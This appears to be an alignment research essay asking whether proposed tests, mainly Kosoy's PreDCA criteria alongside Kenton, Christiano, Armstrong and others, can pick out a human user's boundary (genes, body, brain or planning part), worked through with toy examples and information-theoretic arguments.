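In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slides the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30%.

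The experimenters can now change the rules and give the mouse time to learn the new ones. If they put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the mouse should start heading left. If they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also start heading left. Adapting in these ways would show that the mouse's choice of direction is a decision.

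To find the goal, the experimenters have to distinguish what the mouse wants from what only helps the mouse get it. They could hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position only mattered as a way to reach the cheese.

A thermostat on its own is not an agent under this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before and makes the room colder and colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained program whose policy no longer changes and the training process that produced it. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates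 them.

### A gene lineage and an animal

Evolution also creates things, so the test should apply to a lineage of genes. If warmth became a sign that oxygen was about to increase, a single *E. coli* cell would still switch off its respiration genes when warmed, and would fail the test. Its descendants might pass, since bacteria can evolve a weaker response when the relationship between temperature and oxygen reverses, as Horibe and Suzuki note.

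An animal can respond much faster by learning. Suppose that a species of bird eats red and blue berries and that chicks inherit a preference for one colour. At first 99% of them prefer red. The red berries then become mildly poisonous. A bird that eats them feels ill and learns to avoid them within a month. Chicks that inherit a preference for blue don't have to learn this by getting ill, and they leave 10% more offspring. If we ignore sexual reproduction, the ratio of blue-preferring to red-preferring chicks grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. To go from 1:99 to 99:1 it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes 97 generations.

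| Time since the change | What an adult bird eats | Chicks born preferring blue |
|---|---|---|
| One meal | Red and blue | 1% |
| One month | Blue | 1% |
| 97 generations | Blue | 99% |

Which system counts as the agent depends partly on how long the observer waits. After one meal, neither the bird nor the lineage passes the test. After a month, the bird passes but the lineage fails. The lineage passes after 97 generations, long after the original bird has died. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse time to find out about the change, but a lineage can adapt through selection only if some of its members leave fewer descendants.

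The choice of variables also matters. An observer who recorded only the diets of adult birds would see no difference between the second month and the 97th generation, and so would miss the lineage's response. The learning would be missed if the observer recorded only the inherited preferences of chicks.

The bird and the lineage also respond to different things. Suppose the red berries made birds sterile without making them feel ill. A bird would have no reason to stop eating them, but a preference for blue would still spread through the population. The test would then assign the lineage a goal related to offspring and the bird a goal related to how food makes it feel. Both results are correct, so anyone asking about the bird's goal still has to specify whether they mean the individual bird or its lineage.

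*Discovering Agents*, the team's online summary of its paper of the same name, accepts part of this, saying that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. It applies the test to a learning program with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The test finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to give accurate advice. A commenter replied that it would be better to treat the critic as part of how a single agent makes its decisions. The commenter also doubted that we can always separate a decision from the rule behind it, since a person can adopt a new rule after a single event.

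### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find the boundary with statistics instead. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the blanket's state, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used this idea to describe how an organism's senses and muscles form a blanket between it and its surroundings.

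In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that such a model can contain blankets that have nothing to do with organisms. Suppose a storm makes a woman late for work only by slowing the traffic. The traffic is then a blanket between the storm and her arrival time, but it isn't the boundary of an organism. Adding or removing variables can also change the blankets. To use a blanket as an organism's boundary, we need some other reason to think that the model divides the world in the right place.

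### Naming the person instead

If observation can't determine the boundary, an AI's designers could state who the person is. Several proposals do this in different ways.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot share a reward but only the person knows what earns it. Both can earn more if the robot learns this, so the person may act differently from someone working alone.

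Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 55 cents to her and a staple 45. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.10, instead of one of each, worth $1.00. But if the robot takes two paperclips as a request for 90 more, the two of them make 92 paperclips, worth $50.60. If she makes one of each and the robot follows with 50 of each, they make 51 of each, worth $51.00. She should therefore make one of each. An observer who assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she values the two items equally.

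The game provides no method for finding Harriet. Its rules already list her three actions, on the assumption that the robot can recognise them and that they come from someone who knows what she wants and plays the game well. If she makes staples out of habit, the robot will treat the habit as information about her values.

Paul Christiano's *indirect normativity* (2012) identifies a person from a recording of many signals going into and out of their brain. A mathematical definition picks out the simplest program that would turn those inputs into those outputs. We then imagine giving this program a comfortable simulated environment, an extremely powerful computer and as much time to think as it needs, after which it writes down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise that function, although it would have to estimate what the function is because it couldn't run the whole process.

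This handles the smoker better than choosing a part of her brain would. The simulated smoker can think about her cravings for a thousand years if necessary and decide for herself how much they should count. But whoever sets up the recording still draws a boundary by choosing which signals to record. The simplest program that fits the data might also include faults in the recording equipment, or be a hostile simulator of the kind that worried Christiano. And we have to trust that the person's values would survive such a long, strange experience.

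In Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, the AI's goal refers to two files instead of describing a person. Maya receives one file, which contains a question, spends a day on it and saves her answer in the other. To find out how she would answer a different question, we locate the original question file in a mathematical model of the world, replace its question with the new one, and work out what the answer file would have contained a day later. She could use the day to write a further question for another copy of the interval, so a chain of such days could add up to years of thought.

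A file is much easier to locate than a person. If the question includes 1,000 random bits, the chance that another 1,000-bit string matches them by accident is 1 in 2^1000. There are only about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe, so an accidental copy is extremely unlikely. This works only if we restrict how the AI may read data from the physical world. Otherwise, with a contrived code, any rock could be read as containing the file, as with the chess program, so the proposal needs to penalize complex codes.

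The proposal also depends on the assumptions that replacing the file would leave the rest of the world unchanged and that nothing interferes with the answer during the day. In effect, the agent is everything that turns the question into the answer, including Maya's brain, her notes, her lunch and the colleague who shares strong opinions with her.

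## Whether the proposed tests can separate genes, body, brain and brain part

Designers who name the person in advance, or give the AI a file to look for, settle part of the agent boundary by hand. Kosoy hopes to avoid this, so her protocol has to identify Maya using only precursor status, closeness to the AI, the agency score and perhaps a rough model of humans. When she discusses user identification, she deals mainly with rivals outside the user, such as other AIs, animals, aliens and simulators. Maya's genes, her body, her brain and the planning part of her brain are harder to tell apart, because all four are present wherever she is. Kosoy doesn't apply her tests to these four candidates, so the verdicts below are inferred from her definitions.

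### All four could have prevented the AI

Maya's genes, her body, her brain and the planning part of her brain are all precursors, because each could have prevented the AI from existing. The planning part could have decided against pressing the button. Her brain could have sent no signal to her finger, and her body could have run a high fever that kept her in bed. Her genes could have built a brain with no interest in computers.

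This result was inevitable for the nested candidates, because a brain can do anything its planning part can do by leaving its other parts as they were. If a part is a precursor, any whole that contains it is one too, so the test can never eliminate an outer candidate while keeping one inside it. The test rarely eliminates inner candidates either, and even Maya's heart passes because it could have stopped.

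The genes pose an extra difficulty because Kosoy and Appel treat a program's output as a mathematical fact, so changing the output changes it everywhere the program runs. A common gene variant runs in millions of people, perhaps including the engineers who designed the AI. Considered as a program, the variant therefore had far more opportunity to prevent the AI than Maya did.

### Closeness to the AI favours the outer boundary

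Kosoy's closeness test measures how much information an agent receives from the AI and sends back within a short time. The test rules out Maya's genes. They shaped her brain mostly before she was born, and nothing on the AI's display can affect what they did then. Genes in her living neurons do respond to experience, some within minutes, but their response could hardly depend on which of 64 characters had appeared on a screen, and they couldn't send information back in time.

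The other three candidates all process the same signals. Suppose again that the AI displays 100 random characters of 6 bits each. Maya's body receives all 100 through her eyes (600 bits), her brain receives 95 (570 bits), and the planning part of her brain receives 40 (240 bits).

Different figures could produce a tie, but they couldn't reverse the order. Let X be what the AI displays, Y everything that enters the body and Z everything that enters the planning part. If X affects Z only through Y, then

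I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. To see why it holds, we can write the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because everything Z contains about X came through Y. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

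A rule that picks the candidate receiving the most information will therefore pick the outermost one, unless there is a tie. That candidate could extend beyond Maya's body, since Maya and her desk together receive at least as much information as Maya does, and the whole world outside the AI receives all of it. Only the requirement that the user be an agent could exclude these larger candidates, so excluding them depends on the agency score.

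A test based on speed has the same bias. A signal takes tens of milliseconds to get from the eye to the brain's visual areas, and a command takes about another 20 milliseconds to get from the brain to the hand, so the body can exchange signals with the AI slightly faster than the brain can.

In a later exchange with Soto, Kosoy said that every agent within some threshold would count as a user, not just the closest one. But with a threshold of five seconds, Maya's body, brain and planning part would count as three users, so the AI would discard the true hypothesis. To count only the body, someone would have to set the threshold within a gap of perhaps a tenth of a second, and they would know where to set it only if they had already chosen the boundary.

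### What the AI can detect

It is less clear which candidate sends the most information back. Kosoy doubts whether the AI can detect every nerve signal from the user's brain, and so seems to assume that those signals are the user's outputs. That would put the boundary around the brain.

The brain we imagined earlier, with a million output fibres, produces 6 billion binary outputs a minute, while Maya's 20 key presses carry 120 bits. If we measure closeness by the number of bits that arrive, the brain isn't penalised for its undetected signals. It scores very poorly if we instead use the share of an agent's output that arrives, whereas the planning part scores well because most of what it decided in that minute was which keys to press.

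The planning part may even transmit more bits than the body. Kosoy measures an agent's influence by having it act at random. If the planning part picks letters at random, Maya's trained hands type them and 120 bits arrive. If her muscles receive random signals, her hands jerk about and may hit hardly any keys. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the body transmits at least as many bits as the planning part only if we choose the most informative distribution of random actions for the body, and those actions might look a lot like typing.

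A camera would change the result again, because thrashing is easy to see. A cap of electrodes on Maya's scalp would let the AI detect some brain activity that never reaches her muscles. The boundary that performs best can therefore depend on the AI's equipment, even if Maya stays the same.

### Larger candidates can earn more bits

In the worked example with 26 choices, an AI that ignored the simplicity penalty and went by the highest score would choose the body and serve fitness. The body's lead over the planning part is tiny, and it disappears if we double the number of choices of each kind without changing how the creature makes them.

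| Agent | Highest-scoring goal | 26 choices | 52 choices | Share of maximum (26 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | fitness | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 100% |
| Body | fitness | 6.11 bits | 10.71 bits | 24% |
| Brain | reward | 5.12 bits | 9.07 bits | 37% |
| Planning part | values | 6.00 bits | 12.00 bits | 100% |

(The genes choose one wiring however long we watch, so their score stays the same.)

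Each agent's inferred goal is unchanged, but the planning part now has the highest score. But if the original creature had 120 bodily reactions instead of 12, all good for its fitness, the body would score about 97 bits and the planning part would still score 6. A real body constantly heals cuts and fights infections, so it could score far higher than the planning part, but that would not be evidence of what the person wants.

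ADAM, Kosoy's newer agency score, counts bits of program instead of choices, so a longer program can have a higher score. The body's program contains the brain's, so its maximum possible score will usually be higher. But the body may not actually score higher, because its parts may work against each other. In the worked example, reward scored far lower for the body than for the brain because the bodily reactions were all unpleasant. If all the parts serve one goal, though, adding useful machinery should generally raise the score.

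We could remove the advantage of size by dividing each score by its maximum, but this favours very small agents. The genes and the planning part tie at 100%, and so would a single reflex that makes one choice and gets it right.

A fairer comparison would test every account on the same behaviour. Recording all 26 choices takes 26 bits if we know nothing about the creature's goals. If we know that the body serves fitness in 19 of the 26 choices, a good code saves about 4.15 bits. If we say that the bodily reactions serve fitness, the food choices serve reward and the deliberate choices serve values, we can predict every choice and save all 26 bits. The three-agent account is better if describing the two extra goals and the divisions between the parts takes less than the difference, about 21.85 bits.

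This seems a sensible way to compare boundaries, but it can return three agents when the AI needs one user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't offer such a comparison, and none of its open problems about ADAM concerns a policy and one of its parts.

Kosoy's protocol counts everything above an agency threshold, so she might reply that it doesn't need to rank agents. But a threshold can isolate only the highest scorer. If Maya's body scored 900 bits, her brain 700 and her planning part 500, a threshold of 800 would select only her body, and any threshold low enough to include her brain would also include the body.

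### A model of humans would have to contain the boundary

The rough model of humans in PreDCA's classifier might be enough to distinguish Maya from her cat. But her brain and its planning part are both human, and they differ mainly in where their inputs and outputs are.

The candidates are programs, so the model can't identify them by physical features such as arms and legs. Soto similarly objected that the designers could describe only the computational properties of human thought, not its physical ones. The classifier will favour the body if the designers describe a program that turns light and sound into movement, and the planning part if they describe one that compares plans. Either way, the designers have drawn the boundary by hand when writing the model.

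This objection may not be fatal, since Christiano's indirect normativity also relies on a human choice of boundary. But if the designers chose the boundary, Kosoy's tests would no longer identify it, and the designers would face the same value judgement as the smoker's helper.

Soto also thought a model of human thought would need to be very precise to keep out hostile simulators. In late 2022 Kosoy told him she no longer considered such a model necessary. Without such a model, only causal closeness and the agency score remain to separate the body, the brain and the planning part.

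### An empty room is not enough

Kosoy anticipated part of the problem when she warned, with *The Fly* in mind, against having a second agent in the room. The designers can remove the cat, but they can't separate Maya from her planning part. If parts of a person count as agents, any room with a person in it contains more than one agent.

An obvious amendment is to count nested candidates as a single user. The AI would then keep the true hypothesis, but it would still need to know whose goal to serve, because the body, brain and planning part have three different goals in the worked example. The choice wouldn't matter if the goals agreed, as Kosoy suggested they might for crude simulated copies of the user, which could turn out to be agents with similar goals.

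*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also addresses the claim that a person consists of several agents. It allows that the framework may need an extension for this, but suggests that these agents might effectively behave as one because of *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike can cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same decision. Kosoy applies this idea both to agents that exist at the same time and to a person at different times. She prefers to start with the simplest model, in which a person is one agent, and complicate it only when necessary.

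The reply is fairly convincing for a person at different times. The Maya who sets an alarm for six and the Maya who hears it reason in much the same way, and both benefit from keeping to a common plan. The reply is much less convincing for Maya and her immune system, which doesn't reason about decisions.

### When parts merge into one agent

Economic reasoning provides another way for parts to become one agent. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings can describe these preferences, but two subagents can if one prefers pepperoni, the other prefers mushroom, and either can veto a trade.

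*Why Not Subagents?* is also titled "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In economics, a market is complete if people can make a deal about every possible circumstance. Suppose one part of Maya wants to work and another wants to rest. On Monday, working is worth 10 to the first and resting is worth 2 to the second. On Saturday, the figures are 2 and 10. If each part can veto a change, Maya continues whatever she is already doing. If that is equally likely to be work or rest, each part can expect a total of 6 over the two days. If the parts agree that she will work on Monday and rest on Saturday, each gets 10. After enough deals like this, Maya would act on one consistent set of preferences.

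The parts have to be able to make such deals and keep them. A smoker's planning can restrain her craving by leading her to hide the cigarettes, but the craving can't agree to fewer cigarettes now in return for more at the weekend. Genes and immune cells can't make agreements with her brain either. So bargaining might merge some parts of the brain, but it gives no reason to expect one goal for the genes, body and brain.

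Some people doubt that the parts are agents. In an online discussion, one commenter argued that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. If that is right, the planning part should get a low agency score and be ruled out, but we would still have to choose between the brain and the body.

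The same question arises for larger groups. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit gives corporations and their departments, and states and their citizens, as examples of agents composed of other agents. Game theory normally treats all players as being on the same level, so it has no rule for when a company and its accounts department should count as two players.

### Does alignment presuppose a person?

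Kosoy's most fundamental reply is that we can't call an AI good or safe without assuming that people have values. Someone who denies that people have values therefore can't object that an AI serves the wrong ones. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that when we ask which AI we should build, we treat ourselves as agents who can choose according to our values.

This is a good reason to exclude the genes, since we aren't asking which AI would be best for them. It also counts against treating fitness as the body's goal. But it relies on our purpose in looking for an agent, which brings Kosoy close to the view that the observer chooses the boundary. It also doesn't settle how much of the smoker's brain belongs to the person whose values matter.

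Another of Kosoy's arguments might help with that. She says that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and change it once they learn about it, unless the mistake is too minor to bother with. We could turn this into a test by telling Maya about something she or her body does and seeing whether it changes. She may start walking out of bad films if she learns that she stays only because she has paid, but her fever will continue even if she learns that it is doing no good. The processes that respond to such information would then be inside the boundary, and the rest would be part of the environment.

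Kosoy doesn't propose this test, and its result would be hard to interpret for the smoker. The smoker has known for years that smoking is harmful, and she still smokes. We could conclude that the craving is outside the boundary, or that she has considered the facts and prefers to smoke.

### Armstrong's test for subagents

In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Stuart Armstrong proposed finding agents by their importance instead of their closeness to the AI. The agent is whatever part of the world's state, at the moment a superintelligent AI starts running, would be most valuable to know about or change. To make this more precise, he imagined a passive agent that wants only to gather resources. It sees everything but can pass only limited information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly report the AI, which is a rival for the same resources.

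Armstrong extends the test to *subagents*, which are agents that the first agent creates. Finding a powerful subagent is strong evidence that a powerful agent existed earlier, so knowing about both is worth less than the sum of their separate values. A sudden shift of importance from one place to another could mean that the agent has created a subagent. If changing the first agent's goal is still very valuable after the shift, that agent probably still controls the subagent.

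We can apply the same calculations to parts of a person. Suppose knowing the state of Maya's planning part is worth 10 and knowing the state of her whole brain is worth 11. Knowing both is worth 11, because the brain's state already includes the planning part's. From this we could tell that one candidate is inside the other. Because the passive agent can send only a little information, it would probably leave out most of the brain and report what Maya is planning. The limit on information therefore favours the inner boundary, whereas Kosoy's closeness test tends to favour the outer one.

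The result also depends on when we make the change. A few changes to the DNA of the fertilised egg that became Maya could mean that she never builds an AI. The same changes in one of her skin cells 30 years later would probably do nothing. The genes could therefore be the most important candidate at conception, and the planning part of her brain the most important on the day she presses the button.

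Armstrong accepts that the test doesn't exactly identify agents, though he argues that anything it picked out by mistake would also be very important. A commenter replied that the test really defines powerful things. That is a serious problem for finding the user, because just before Maya starts the AI, changing the state of a fuse might be more valuable than changing anything in her brain.

### A model small enough to solve

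ELSI's research project *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World* plans to study which physical systems we can consistently interpret as agents, using an "interpretation map", a function that takes the state of a system and returns an agent's beliefs and goals. According to the project description, some systems will probably have more than one consistent interpretation and others none. Somebody would have to calculate Kosoy's measures for a system with nested agents to find out whether they favour one of these interpretations.

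The system could be very small. Suppose a creature starts an AI by pressing a button when it sees a red sign. The AI then shows it pictures, each of which is red or blue and bright or dim, with all four combinations equally likely. The planning part sees only the colour and controls the button. The brain also sees the brightness and controls blinking. The body also detects whether germs are present and controls fever. The genes determine which of two wirings the creature has, one that makes it press the button when it sees red and one that never makes it press.

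To apply the tests, we assume that the AI can detect button presses, blinks and fevers. The last column gives the optimisation score for the goal "press the button when you see red", which the creature always achieves. We calculate this score by treating all policies as equally likely.

| Candidate | Could have prevented the AI | Bits received per picture | Most bits sent back per picture | Possible policies | Optimisation score |
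|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Planning part | Yes | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Brain | Yes | 2 | 2 | 256 | 4 bits |
| Body | Yes | 2 | 3 | 16,777,216 | 8 bits |

The body scores 8 bits and the planning part 2 for the same button presses. A random policy for the planning part has to match the presses in two situations, red and blue, while one for the body has to match them in eight, because the body could respond differently to each combination of colour, brightness and germs. ADAM should remove most of this difference, since "press when you see red" is a short program for either candidate.

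The next step would be to add conflicts between goals to the model, using situations in which fitness, reward and values favour different actions, as in the example with 26 choices. Researchers could replace K, which no algorithm can compute, with the length of the shortest program in a small fixed language, and then calculate ADAM for every boundary.

The tests should also vary things that shouldn't affect who the user is, such as the number of germs, the length of the record and the quality of the AI's camera. If the same boundary came out best every time, that would be the first real evidence that Kosoy's measures can find one. If a better camera moved the boundary from the brain to the body, an AI using the method could end up serving a different goal after a hardware upgrade. The tests should also include a creature whose parts all share a goal, to check that the method doesn't split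 it into several agents.
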